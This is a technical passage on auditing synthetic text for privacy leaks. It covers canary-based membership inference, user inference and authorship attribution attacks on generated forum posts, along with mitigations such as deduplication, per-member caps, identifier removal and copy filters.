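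A raw score still favours canaries made of common pairs. "Leeks need water" would probably score higher than "leeks hate jazz" even if the generator had trained only on the latter. Meeus and colleagues corrected for this with reference models. The attacker trains several more generators on similar text, adds the canary to the training data of half of them, and has each one write its own synthetic archive. The corrected score is

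P(c) / ( (1/M) · Σ P<sub>j</sub>(c) ),

where P(c) is the canary's probability in the released archive, and P<sub>j</sub>(c) is its probability in the archive from reference generator j, out of M. In the example, "leeks hate jazz" has a probability of 8 in a million after training. If four reference archives give it 8, 4, 1 and 1 in a million, the average is 3.5 and the corrected score is about 2.3. Without training on the canary, the score would have been about 0.3. "Leeks need water" would score close to 1 in either case.

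With access to the model, Meeus and colleagues could separate included from excluded canaries almost perfectly. Attacks on the synthetic text alone did much worse. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, report that these attacks reached AUCs of 0.62 to 0.77 on canaries that appeared 12 to 16 times in the training data. A canary had to appear about eight times as often to be as detectable from the text as from the model. Keeping the model private therefore protected the training records considerably, but the synthetic text still leaked some information about which records were included.

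### Strange canaries and ordinary openings

Auditors often choose strange canaries because a model has to change its weights more to learn a surprising text. Meeus and colleagues found that more surprising canaries made attacks on the model stronger, but made attacks weaker when the attacker had access only to synthetic text. The model had memorised the strange canaries but seldom generated text that reflected them.

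A hypothetical calculation shows why. Suppose a canary opens with unusual words that the generator writes in only one of every ten million posts, but the generator completes the canary 90% of the time after writing them. In an archive of 100,000 posts, the expected number of copies is 0.009. If the canary instead opens with an ordinary phrase that starts one post in a thousand, and the generator completes it only 5% of the time, the expected number is about five.

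Meeus and colleagues therefore recommend canaries with an ordinary opening and a surprising ending. The opening makes the generator likely to start producing the canary, and the ending is distinctive enough to show that the generator has learned it.

This design helps only slightly. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, compared several kinds of canary in one experiment, using the two-word method without reference models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 1.8% of the canaries with ordinary openings, 1.4% of real emails used as canaries, and 1.3% of strings of random tokens. Guessing would identify 1%. The design also takes its openings from real private records, so the tester can no longer inspect or share the canaries freely.

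### High-temperature canaries and a proxy model

Mitchell and colleagues made two changes to the audit. First, they had a language model write the canaries at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common in its output. At temperature T, the model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two words have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%.

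The prompt asked for a plausible internal email at an American energy company around 2000, and the model was given no private emails. At a temperature of 0.8, it wrote ordinary business messages. At a temperature of 2, its emails began sensibly and then drifted into nonsense. Canaries of this second kind are unusual enough to stand out but close enough to the model's usual writing for it to learn them easily.

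Mitchell and colleagues also changed how they attacked the synthetic text. A canary may slightly alter the topics or wording of thousands of synthetic emails without making any particular pair of words much more common. To detect these small effects, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the synthetic emails. They attacked this proxy model in the usual way, by comparing its probability for each canary with the original model's.

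The test used Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned in a single pass through about 466,000 Enron emails. For each type of canary, 3,000 were in the training data and 3,000 were kept out. At ten copies each, the canaries made up 6.4% of the training emails. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100,000 synthetic emails, and the proxy trained on these for five passes.

| Canary | Copies | Two-word method, 1% false positives | Proxy model, 1% false positives | Proxy model, 10% false positives |
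|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 64.5% |
| Ordinary opening, surprising ending | 10 | 1.8% | 17.2% | 39.4% |
| Real Enron emails | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 31.5% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 17.1% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 3 | 1.1% | 2.8% | 16.6% |
| Temperature 2 | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 14.3% |

Each percentage is the share of included canaries that the attack identified. With ten copies, the proxy revealed a leak that the two-word method almost entirely missed. With three copies, even the proxy was not much better than guessing, so these results do not suggest that an attacker could easily detect a post that appeared once.

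The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meeus and colleagues' method because Mitchell and colleagues left out the reference generators. They made this choice because a forum normally has one archive to test. They expect that reference generators would strengthen both attacks.

Mitchell and colleagues' main measure is µ, the distance in standard deviations between the centres of two bell curves, one for the scores of included canaries and one for those of excluded canaries. For canaries at a temperature of 2, µ was 2.50 with the proxy and 0.16 with the two-word method. However, each figure is the highest µ at any threshold. If the curves were 2.5 standard deviations apart, the attack would identify 57% of the canaries at a 1% false-positive rate, but it identified only 33%. The rates in the table are therefore a better guide to the size of the leak.

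The paper's text describes training the proxy on the synthetic emails alone, but its pseudocode also includes the planted canaries in the proxy's training data, which would make the test worthless. The results fit the text better, because the attack did far worse with the proxy than with a model of this size trained directly on ten copies of similar canaries, where it identified them perfectly.

Even the stronger attack on the text identified only a third of the canaries at a 1% false-positive rate, whereas someone with the fine-tuned model could identify all of them. Mitchell and colleagues did not vary the number of synthetic emails, so they could not tell whether a larger release would narrow this gap.

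The proxy increases the computing needed for the audit, since training it took as much as fine-tuning the original generator. The canaries can also make the synthetic text less realistic. Mitchell and colleagues still recommend planting them in the training run for the model the organisation will use, because a separate model might leak differently. They suggest a real audit might use fewer canaries than theirs did.

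### Real records that appear once

Canaries show what a generator can leak, but a typical post does not appear ten times in the training data. Sun and colleagues therefore ran text-only attacks on real records that they had inserted only once. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on small collections of 604 to 5,102 records. For each setting, they generated 100 synthetic collections, about half of them from models whose training data included a target record. The targets in the table below were unusual records whose embeddings were far from the average.

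| Collection | Best AUC | Members identified at 5% false positives or fewer | AUC with Meeus and colleagues' methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about drug side effects | 0.80 | 53% | 0.63 |
| Financial news | 0.79 | 34% | 0.65 |
| EU legal documents | 0.83 | 61% | 0.71 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 0.64 | 14% | 0.61 |

These figures are surprisingly high for records that appeared once. The small size of the collections may partly explain this, because each record makes up a larger share of the training data.

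Sun and colleagues calculated 32 different scores and reported the one that worked best. For some scores, they first retrieved the 50 synthetic texts with the most relevant words, then looked for shared character sequences, names or numbers. For others, they compared embeddings. A real attacker would not know in advance which score to choose. When Sun and colleagues chose and combined scores without looking at the test results, the AUC was still 0.76 to 0.79 on the three collections where the leak was strongest, so picking the best score afterwards does not explain most of the effect.

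Sun and colleagues also tested two generators that do not fine-tune a model on the private records, and reported best AUCs of 0.58 to 0.64. With about 50 members and 50 non-members, the AUC of a useless score typically varies by about 0.05 either side of 0.5, and the best of 32 such scores could easily reach 0.6. Selecting the best score may therefore explain these weaker results, so they are weak evidence of a leak.

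Giving the attacker more information made little difference. Calibrating with similar real records raised the best AUC by an average of 0.009, and access to the generator's training procedure did not raise it. The reference generators needed for the corrected two-word score may therefore add little if the attacker can choose among many other scores.

Sun and colleagues tested whether unusual texts are at greater risk than ordinary ones by attacking unusual and random records from the legal documents under the same conditions. At a 5% false-positive rate, they identified 50% of the unusual records that were in the training data and 12% of the random ones. The AUCs differed by only 0.07, which was within the margin of error, so a tester who looked only at the AUC would have missed the greater risk to unusual records.

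For the posts about drug side effects, however, attacks on random posts had about the same AUC as attacks on unusual ones. Across all the collections, Sun and colleagues found no property of a record, such as its length or how unusual it was, that reliably predicted whether it would leak. Their groups of records were too small to reveal weak relationships, but the result is a reason not to assume that removing the oddest posts would make a forum's archive safe.

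### Testing whether a person took part

In membership inference, the attacker has a particular record and tests whether it was in the training data. User inference tests whether any of a person's writing was in the training data, and the attacker needs only other samples of that person's writing.

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, developed an attack of this kind on fine-tuned models. The attacker takes m texts by the person, calculates how probable each one is under the fine-tuned model and under a reference model that has not trained on the person's writing, and averages the differences:

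T = (1/m) · Σ log [ P(x<sub>i</sub> | fine-tuned model) / P(x<sub>i</sub> | reference model) ].

The reference can be the model before fine-tuning. A high T suggests that the fine-tuned model has learned something about how this person writes.

Suppose an attacker has three posts that Dana wrote on another website. Fine-tuning on the gardening archive raised their log probabilities by 8, 4 and 3, so the average increase, T, is 5. Training on gardening posts makes a model better at predicting gardening posts in general, so the attacker has to compare Dana with people who were not in the archive. If the log probabilities of Tom's posts rose by 3, 1 and 2, and other people outside the archive also average about 2, then Dana's 5 suggests that the archive included her posts.

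Kandpal and colleagues tested the attack on a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model, which is tiny by 2026 standards. They fine-tuned it on some users' texts and excluded other users entirely. The attacker received texts that the model had not trained on, even for users whose other texts it had trained on.

| Collection | Number of "users" | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 senders | 0.88 |
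| News articles | 2,839 websites | 0.66 |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 accounts | 0.56 |

Two things explain most of the differences. Each Enron sender supplied a much larger share of the training data than a Reddit user did, and emails contain names, addresses and signatures that set their writers apart. In a simplified mathematical model, Kandpal and colleagues show that the average value of T can be at most

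α · χ²,

where α is the person's share of the training data and χ² measures how much their writing differs from everyone else's. If Dana wrote one post in a thousand and χ² is 50, the limit is 0.05, which would be hard to detect. If she wrote one post in twenty, it is 2.5.

On the Enron emails, the attack identified 28% of the senders in the training data at a 5% false-positive rate, but only 4.4% at a 1% rate. The 4.4% figure is very imprecise because 1% of the held-out group is fewer than two people.

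An attacker does not need much text. With one document per user, the AUC was 0.73 for Enron and 0.62 for news, and 50 documents raised the news figure to 0.68. For news, a model with 1.3 billion parameters gave almost the same AUC as the smaller one, although larger models are usually easier targets for membership inference. Kandpal and colleagues did not test any models close to the size of current ones.

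User inference falls between memorisation and authorship attribution. Like a memorisation test, it detects whether a model has learned from a person's writing, but it can work even if the model cannot repeat any of that writing. Kandpal and colleagues measured the loss during fine-tuning on texts that were not in the training data. The loss kept falling for users whose other texts were in the training data and rose for everyone else, and the attack worked better as this gap widened. The model was learning patterns specific to particular people, which can include their subjects and contacts as well as their style.

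Authorship attribution tries to name the person behind an anonymous text, whereas user inference starts with a known person and reveals only that their writing was in the training data. That disclosure is nearly harmless if the data came from a gardening forum, but it could reveal a diagnosis if the data came from a forum about a rare disease.

The attack also needs the fine-tuned model's probabilities, so it does not apply directly to a forum that publishes only text. In principle, an attacker could train a proxy model on the synthetic archive, as Mitchell and colleagues did, and compare its probabilities for Dana's other writing with the original model's. The signal would probably be weaker, because even canaries that appeared ten times were much harder to detect through a proxy.

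### How to read a low score

An attack gives only a lower bound on the risk, because a better attack may succeed on the same synthetic text. A forum that ran only the two-word method on Mitchell and colleagues' synthetic emails would have identified 1.5% of the canaries, barely more than by guessing, and might have approved the release, although 33% could be identified with the proxy.

Attacks on models are improving too. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at the positions where a model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. If fine-tuning has raised the probability of the correct token, the text was probably in the fine-tuning data. The attack requires no training, only running the text once through each of two models. They conclude that earlier methods substantially understated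 the risk from fine-tuned models.

The choice of canaries can also determine an audit's result. In another experiment, Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model with so little protective noise that its formal privacy guarantee was practically meaningless. They set a warning level at which an attack identifies 75% of the included canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of the others. Only some of their high-temperature canaries exceeded it. The real emails, the random tokens and the canaries with ordinary openings stayed below it, so an audit using only these would have missed the problem.

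Repetition makes a canary's score harder to apply to ordinary posts. An attack that identifies 32.7% of the canaries at a 1% false-positive rate implies that ε is at least ln 32.7, or about 3.5, ignoring sampling error. But if each canary appeared ten times, the copies together can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e<sup>10ε</sup>, so the result implies a minimum ε of only about 0.35 for a single record. A low score for canaries that appeared once also does not apply to a phone number that a member has posted in a hundred different messages.

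A forum can test whether a person's writing was in the training data by planting canary users as well as canary posts. Kandpal and colleagues made canary users by inserting the same short string into everything a real account had written. A string of ten tokens raised the test's AUC on Reddit data from 0.56 to 0.65. A member who ends every message with the same line would be closer to these canary users than to the average member.

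## Testing whether synthetic posts can be traced to their authors

User inference can reveal that Dana's writing was in the training data, but it does not link any particular synthetic post to her. The forum can look for such links by running an authorship attribution attack on its synthetic archive before releasing it.

The test is worthwhile even if the original posts were public. Tari and Iamnitchi (2026) point out in *Measuring Privacy vs. Fidelity in Synthetic Social Media Datasets* that a synthetic version can bring back a post that its author has deleted.

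### How the test works

The test requires two separate sets of posts by the same forum members. The generator receives the source posts. The attribution program, or attributor, learns from the reference posts, which represent other writing by these members that an attacker might have collected.

1. Train the attributor on most of the reference posts, labelled by member.
2. Measure how often it names the right member for the remaining reference posts.
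3. Have the generator write synthetic posts, each based on one member's source posts, and record which member that was.
4. Run the attributor on the synthetic posts and count how often it names that member.
5. Compare the result with the accuracy on real posts and with chance.

Accuracy on real posts shows whether the attributor works. If it identifies the right member for only 5% of them, a low score on the synthetic posts is no evidence that they are safe. The forum also needs to keep the source posts out of the attributor's training data. Otherwise the attributor could match copied phrases, and its score would reflect copying as well as writing style.

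With C equally active members, a random guess is right with probability 1/C. But a few members usually write most of the posts, and an attributor trained on them tends to name those members often. A fairer figure for chance is

Σ p<sub>a</sub> q<sub>a</sub>,

where p<sub>a</sub> is the share of synthetic posts based on member a's writing, and q<sub>a</sub> is the share of the attributor's guesses that name a. This is the accuracy to expect if somebody shuffled the guesses at random among the posts. If Dana is behind 10% of the posts and the attributor names her 40% of the time, she alone adds four percentage points.

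### Synthetic tweets in 2016

In *Using Neural Generative Models to Release Synthetic Twitter Corpora*, Ororbia, Linder and Snoke (2016) ran an early version of this test on 627 Twitter users. They trained small neural networks to write one character at a time, using 99 tweets per person. The networks also received a number identifying each person, so they could write new tweets for each one, and every synthetic tweet had a known source author.

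Ororbia and colleagues trained the attributor on about 387,000 other tweets by the same people. It averaged the features of each person's 99 released tweets and ranked all 627 candidates. They tried 20 combinations of features and classifiers, and the table uses the one that worked best on the original tweets. The synthetic rows come from one of their three networks. The similarity scores compare the distribution of each person's words with that in their original tweets, and a score of 1 means the two are identical.

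| Released tweets | Users identified | Similarity of words | Similarity of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hashtags and handles removed | 52% | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Also translated into Arabic and back | 35% | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Synthetic, temperature 0.5 | 56% | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Synthetic, temperature 1 | 44% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Synthetic, temperature 1.5 | 18% | 0.85 | 0.39 |
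| Synthetic, temperature 1.75 | 8% | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Raising the temperature made the tweets harder to trace but also less like English. At 1.75, one tweet included "One has micror liden by did masqs i awake imemiquz". The attributor still identified 8% of the users at that temperature, about 50 times the 0.16% expected from random guessing, presumably because some of each person's usual words and tags survived.

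At a temperature of 1, the synthetic tweets preserved single words much better than translation did and word pairs only slightly better, but they were easier to trace. They were therefore not clearly a better choice than translated tweets, although the researchers could adjust this trade-off by changing the temperature.

### Instagram posts by 132 influencers

Tari and Iamnitchi describe their study as the first systematic test of this attack on synthetic social media text. Ororbia and colleagues had run a similar test a decade earlier, but without large language models as generators. Tari and Iamnitchi used about 116,000 Instagram posts by 132 Dutch influencers, roughly half in Dutch and half in English, with a median length of 14 words. They set aside a sample of 1,216 posts for the generators and used the rest to train and check their attributors.

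The best attributor, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large transformer, named the right influencer for 81% of unseen real posts. It did much better for some influencers than for others because the number of posts per person ranged from 15 to 6,018. This unevenness shows in its macro-F1, which was only 0.58. An influencer's F1 combines the share of their posts that the attributor finds with the share of its guesses for them that are right. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, so every influencer counts equally, however few their posts. When the researchers kept only the most active quarter of the influencers, accuracy was 90% and macro-F1 was 0.88. The attributor was therefore a weak test for people who post little.

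Tari and Iamnitchi generated posts with three models that newer ones have since replaced. With the example prompt, they gave the model real posts and had it write new ones with similar content and style. With the persona prompt, they had the model rewrite posts in the voice of a famous twentieth-century writer, such as Ernest Hemingway or Virginia Woolf, because posts rewritten in the same voice should be hard to tell apart.

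| Posts | Right author named | Hashtags per post | Emojis per post | Topics shared with the real posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 81% | 2.89 | 0.94 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, examples | 29.7% | 2.00 | 0.67 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, persona | 22.8% | 1.28 | 0.09 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1, examples | 21.4% | 1.38 | 1.19 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1, persona | 16.5% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, examples | 21.0% | 1.41 | 1.08 | 14 |
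| GPT-4o, persona | 22.2% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 9 |

Guessing uniformly among 132 people would be right 0.76% of the time, and always naming the most prolific influencer would be right about 5% of the time. All six results are well above both rates, so the synthetic posts could still be traced far more often than by chance.

Personas helped with Gemini and DeepSeek but not with GPT-4o. The increase for GPT-4o, from 21.0% to 22.2%, is about 15 of 1,216 posts and could easily be chance. Tari and Iamnitchi suggest an explanation based on embeddings. For nine of the ten writers, DeepSeek's posts in that writer's voice were closer together than its posts in general. The same was true for eight writers with Gemini but only five with GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's personas may not have made different influencers' posts more alike.

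### What the attributor may have recognised

The posts in this experiment still contained hashtags, tags of other users and web addresses. An influencer who always tags the same sponsor is easy to identify without any analysis of style. Tari and Iamnitchi did not repeat the test without these markers, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy the markers explain.

Branding markers such as hashtags seem to help identify authors. An attributor based on weighted word counts named the right author for 58% of real posts, compared with 32% for one based on traits such as sentence length, punctuation and emoji counts. Across the six synthetic sets, accuracy was also higher where posts had more hashtags, with a correlation of 0.86, although six points are too few to prove much. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of such markers on synthetic Reddit posts by masking handles, hashtags, links, numbers,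 emojis and repeated punctuation before generation. The share of accounts that an attack placed among its eight best guesses fell from 63.7% to 13.5%. This result does not separate branding from style either, because repeated punctuation such as "??" is a writing habit.

The comparison between the prompts similarly fails to separate style from content. Tari and Iamnitchi argue that if a change as drastic as a literary persona does not prevent attribution, milder changes of style are unlikely to. However, the persona prompt also included an instruction to preserve each post's meaning. A post about a particular brand of running shoes might lose every trace of the influencer's style and still be easy to attribute from its subject. A tester could separate the two effects by adding a control like Wang and colleagues', in which a model writes from a summary alone.

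The accuracy for the example prompt is also hard to interpret. Each prompt contained several posts and asked for five new ones, but Tari and Iamnitchi do not say whether the examples in a prompt always came from one influencer. If some prompts mixed influencers, some synthetic posts would be labelled with the wrong author, and the result would understate the risk.

The three models received the influencers' posts only in the prompt, and none had been fine-tuned on them. The results therefore show what can pass from a prompt into the output, not what a model would retain from training on the same posts.

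### Five hundred timelines from a support site

In *Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation from User Generated Text*, Chim, Ive and Liakata (2025) used posts from TalkLife, a peer-support site for mental health. They rewrote 500 timelines, each a sequence of one person's posts, and tried to identify the original authors among about 37,900 users with 8.7 million posts.

The matcher breaks each post into overlapping runs of three characters and uses MinHash, a fast approximate method, to find posts that share many of these runs. For each synthetic timeline, it counts the near-duplicates in every user's history and attributes the timeline to the user with the most.

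Chim and colleagues also measured how useful the rewritten posts were by training a program on them to detect changes in mood and testing it on real timelines. The last column of the table gives the program's recall, which is how much of the real periods of gradual change it found.

| Method | Timelines traced to their author | Recall for gradual mood changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 100% | 0.34 |
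| Rule-based masking of style | 99% | 0.34 |
| Translation through German | 97% | 0.33 |
| Translation through Chinese | 73% | 0.26 |
| Paraphrase meant to remove style | 45% | 0.26 |
| Paraphrase with a different sentence structure | 31% | 0.34 |
| First of several LLaMA paraphrases | 5% | 0.30 |
| Second of several LLaMA paraphrases | 4% | 0.31 |
| Differentially private rewriter, ε = 50 | 0% | 0.04 |

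The 100% for the original posts is expected, because the matcher searched a pool that contained them. This is also the main difference from Tari and Iamnitchi's test, in which the attacker had other posts by the same people but not the source posts. Chim and colleagues describe their attacker, who has all the posts, as a worst case, but it is a realistic one for a public site that somebody has copied in full.

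A near-duplicate search partly measures how much text was copied. The rule-based masking method had performed best in a competition for hiding authorship, yet the search traced 99% of the timelines that the method rewrote. It makes small edits, such as splitting sentences and replacing words, so its output still shares most of its characters with the original. The search would have traced just as many timelines even if those edits had removed every stylistic habit that an expert could use to identify the author.

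For the same reason, the 5% for LLaMA does not show that the paraphrases hid the writers' styles. When Chim and colleagues compared style embeddings, the LLaMA paraphrases had a similarity of 0.52 to the originals, while translation through German had 0.83. That suggests the paraphrases lost much of the style, but an average similarity cannot show whether an attributor with years of somebody's posts could still identify that person. The researchers tried stylometric matching early on, but it worked only for single posts and did not scale to full histories.

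The differentially private rewriter probably scored 0% because it destroyed the text. Its formal guarantee is practically meaningless at ε = 50, and for the timelines it added even less noise than that guarantee requires, because it treated each post separately. The same rewriter turned a short tweet into a passage beginning "This article is over 2 years old". Posts like that are hard to trace, but the program trained on them found almost none of the gradual mood changes.

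### Fidelity and traceability

In all three studies, the synthetic text closest to the originals was generally the easiest to trace. In Tari and Iamnitchi's experiment, Gemini with the example prompt kept the most hashtags and topics, and its posts had the highest attribution accuracy. DeepSeek with personas kept the fewest hashtags, introduced ten topics that did not match any in the real posts, and had the lowest attribution accuracy.

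Even the most traceable posts differed considerably from the originals in tone and length. With the example prompt, GPT-4o kept the positive tone of 90% of positive posts but the negative tone of only 18% of negative ones, which would make the collection unsuitable for studying complaints. With personas, Gemini showed the opposite pattern, keeping 80% of negative posts negative but only 41% of positive posts positive. Example prompts also produced shorter posts, averaging about 17 to 22 words, compared with 35 for the originals.

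How much paraphrasing reduces the usefulness of forum data depends on what researchers want to do with it. In Chim and colleagues' mood experiment, paraphrases with a different sentence structure were as good as the originals for finding gradual changes, although the matcher traced only 31% of these paraphrases. The first LLaMA paraphrases lowered recall only slightly on the same task. But when Chim and colleagues used the same method on transcripts of phone conversations, the error rate of a program that divided the speech into questions, answers and other acts rose from 0.36 to 0.69.

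The method of rewriting may affect attribution risk less than how much style it keeps. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) tested several ways of rewriting posts. On two of its three collections, the methods preserved style to a similar degree, and all but one had similar attribution risk.

### Attackers who know the generator

Synthetic posts can differ greatly from the data used to train an attributor only on real posts. If a generator removes most hashtags and shortens every post, the attributor may fail because it relied on hashtags and post length, even though the text still contains other habits of the author.

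*Just Rewrite It Again* (2024) calls this a static attacker. An adaptive attacker knows which generator the organisation used, runs it on the reference posts and trains the attributor on the output, so the attributor can learn which writing habits survive generation. The paper, which is about differentially private rewriting, reports that recent studies all found the adaptive attacker stronger. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) argues that testers must assume an adaptive attacker, because a serious method should not depend on being kept secret.

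Tari and Iamnitchi used a static attacker, so their result of 16.5% to 29.7% probably understates the risk. They estimated that generating synthetic versions of their whole collection would have cost about $1,000, which a determined attacker could afford. A forum can run the adaptive test more easily than an outsider because it already has the generator and the prompts.

Testing posts one at a time can also understate the risk. Ma and colleagues tried to link synthetic Reddit posts by 250 users to the right accounts, using posts from a system designed to prevent such links. Given one post, their attack placed the right account among its eight best guesses 3% to 4% of the time, close to the 3.2% expected by chance. Given 16 posts from the same account, it succeeded 61% to 64% of the time. For posts that a language model had rewritten with an ordinary anonymisation method, the figure was 98%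 to 100%.

In that experiment, the attacker only linked batches of synthetic posts to each other. Identifying the author from a different kind of writing was much harder. When the attacker matched synthetic tweets with news articles by 500 journalists, the top eight candidates included the right journalist 5% to 15% of the time, depending on the generator and the attack, compared with 1.6% by chance.

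The results also depend on the choice of attributor. For Reddit posts rewritten by KiP, an earlier system, a neural attributor given 16 posts placed the right account in its top eight 98% of the time, compared with 64% for one based on short runs of characters and words. But a simple program based on character runs was better than the standard verifier at deciding whether two batches of blog posts had the same author, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.85. No single program is a safe choice for every collection, so the forum should run several and take the highest result seriously.

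Researchers also disagree about how easily a language model can fool these programs. Gupta and Ishihara cite an experiment by Zeng and Nini in which GPT-4o's imitations of particular people failed to fool established verification systems. They also cite one in which attempts to hide an author's identity succeeded up to 92% of the time. A rewriting method that does well against one verifier may only be exploiting that verifier's weakness.

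### When a post has no single author

So far, every synthetic post has had a source author, but a model fine-tuned on the whole gardening forum learns from many authors at once. When it writes "honestly?? fuming", the phrase may reflect Dana's posts, those of three other members with the same habit, or text from its original training. The forum cannot calculate the attributor's accuracy because it has no correct name to check each guess against.

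One way round this, used by Ororbia and colleagues, is to give the model each member's identity during training. The forum could then ask for a post in Dana's name. But these labels would probably teach the model to keep members' styles apart, so the test would overstate the risk from a generator trained without labels. Another way is to treat the author of the most similar source post as the correct answer, but the attributor would again score well by finding copies.

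User inference needs no source author, but Kandpal and colleagues' attack works on the model, not on released text.

A more promising approach is to adapt the held-out control that Amin and colleagues use for rare features. The forum would train the generator on posts by a random half of its members. It would train the attributor on reference posts by all members, chosen in the same way for everyone and never shown to the generator. The attributor would then assign every synthetic post to a member. If it picked members from the generator's training half clearly more often than the other members, that would be evidence of a leak.

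The forum could not treat each post as separate evidence, because an attributor often attributes a large share of unfamiliar texts to a few people. Amin and colleagues' formula for the critical value accounts for this if d<sub>i</sub> is the number of synthetic posts that the attributor assigns to member i.

Suppose there are 1,000 members in two equal halves, 10,000 synthetic posts and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the attributor assigns ten posts to each member, the critical value for posts assigned to training members is about 5,387, or 54% of the total. If it instead assigns 250 posts to each of 20 members and divides the remainder equally among the rest, the critical value rises to about 6,382, or 64%, so the test can miss a real leak when a few members receive many of the posts.

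The forum could make the test more sensitive by recording each member's highest score across all synthetic posts, then calculating how well these scores separate training members from held-out ones. This gives an AUC over people instead of posts. Removing copied passages first would be sensible, because they would also raise training members' scores.

None of the attribution studies described above compares training users with held-out users in this way, and there may be no published study that does. The strength of the effect is therefore unknown, as is the number of synthetic posts a tester would need to detect it. An excess would show that the archive carries information about who was in the training data, but not that any particular post is Dana's. Finding no excess would not rule out a leak that affects only her.

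### Results for each author

Like the AUC, an average accuracy can hide the people at greatest risk. Suppose 100 members have ten synthetic posts each, and the attributor traces 20% of the posts to the right member. It might trace two posts for every member, or all ten for 20 members and none for the others. A forum should therefore report the accuracy for each author alongside the average, including how many authors had most of their posts traced correctly.

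Measuring each author's risk takes more data than measuring the average. Tari and Iamnitchi's 1,216 source posts amount to about nine per influencer, too few to measure anyone's risk precisely. With hundreds of authors, a few will also score high by chance, so the forum should generate more posts for those authors and test again before drawing conclusions.

The forum should also report how often the right author is among the attributor's top k guesses, for example with k = 1, 5 and 10. An attacker who can narrow 5,000 members to ten may be able to identify the author by reading their posts. Each figure should be compared with its own chance baseline, which is k/C for a random ranking of C candidates.

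The study of student texts uses a measure that avoids choosing k. For each post, the tester takes 1 divided by the rank of the true author, so first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 0.1. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank. Dividing it by its chance level gives a ratio, and a ratio of 1 means the attributor does no better than a random ranking. With C candidates, the chance level is

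(1/C) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/C).

Ranking Ma and colleagues' 250 Reddit users at random would give a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.024. Their system scored 0.022 to 0.024 with one post, which is about the same as chance, and 0.40 to 0.44 with 16 posts, which is 16 to 18 times chance. The student study also repeats the test using only candidates whose style is similar to the author's. This shows whether the attributor can pick out an individual or only a group of people who write alike.

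The results for each author should also include wrong guesses. Ma and colleagues warn that making somebody's posts resemble other people's may lead an attacker to blame one of those people, and they recommend checking whether false attributions concentrate on a few users. If the attributor keeps attributing posts based on Dana's writing to Tom, Tom may be held responsible for things he never wrote.

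## Reducing the leak, and what it costs

The gardening forum can clean its archive by removing duplicates, limiting the number of posts from each member and deleting identifiers. It can then block copied output, rewrite the posts, or use a generator with differential privacy. Most of these measures work better against copying than against attribution by style.

Much of the evidence comes from *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, an October 2026 experiment that compared several ways of reducing the leak on the same data. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, on 5,000 computer-generated patient records and 100 canary records. Each canary paired a fictitious patient with an invented medicine, such as "Mabsartinib", and appeared between one and 64 times in the training data. The researchers then gave each model the record up to the medicine's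 name and calculated how likely the model was to produce that name.

### Duplicates and prolific members

Removing duplicates reduces memorisation because the model gets fewer chances to learn the same text. With 64 copies of a canary, gpt-oss had a 69% chance of producing the medicine. With one copy, it would do so about once in 37,000 samples. Qwen's chance fell from 99% to 16%, so removing duplicates would have protected the canaries well in gpt-oss but only partly in Qwen. The comparison is rough because each level of duplication had its own 20 canaries, and some names were harder to learn than others.

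The forum also needs to look for near-copies, such as quoted replies. Even then, it will miss secrets that people repeat in different words. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Panama Papers, leaked files on shell companies that some 300 journalists discussed for a year before publication. Their messages could have revealed the investigation to a model even if no two were alike. Removing duplicates also does little to hide a writer's style, since Dana writes "tho" in posts that otherwise have nothing in common.

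Capping the number of posts per member reduces both risks because it limits how often Dana's phone number and writing habits appear in the training data. It also makes user inference harder by reducing her share of that data. If the forum rewrites posts individually, a cap leaves an attacker with fewer posts by the same person to combine.

Each member's posts could be capped at the median number per member. This would remove the most writing from the most active members, whose posts may be the best in the archive, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* points out.

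### Identifiers and copied passages

Some programs for removing identifiers look for fixed patterns, such as the format of a phone number, and others use a trained model to recognise names and places. *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends replacing the identifiers they find with realistic substitutes, because placeholders can make the synthetic text less useful. Substitutes also make it harder for a reader to spot a real number that the program missed.

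In the medical experiment, an identifier filter from OpenAI barely protected the invented medicines. When Qwen was trained on one copy of a canary, the filter lowered its chance of producing the medicine from 16% to 7%. With 64 copies, the filter lowered it from 99% to 94%. The result shows that revealing details other than identifiers stay in the text. It does not show that the filter missed many identifiers, because the filter was not designed to remove medicines. In a record printed in full in the paper, the filter replaced the patient's name, address and social security number but left her date of birth.

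Removing identifiers takes away some clues to authorship, such as signatures and tagged friends, but leaves the writing style alone.

The forum can block copied output by comparing every synthetic post with the archive and discarding any that shares, say, 11 consecutive words with a real post. Like the search for copied strings, this filter misses slightly altered passages, and phone numbers need a separate check because they are too short. The filter also protects only the output that passes through it, not the model itself.

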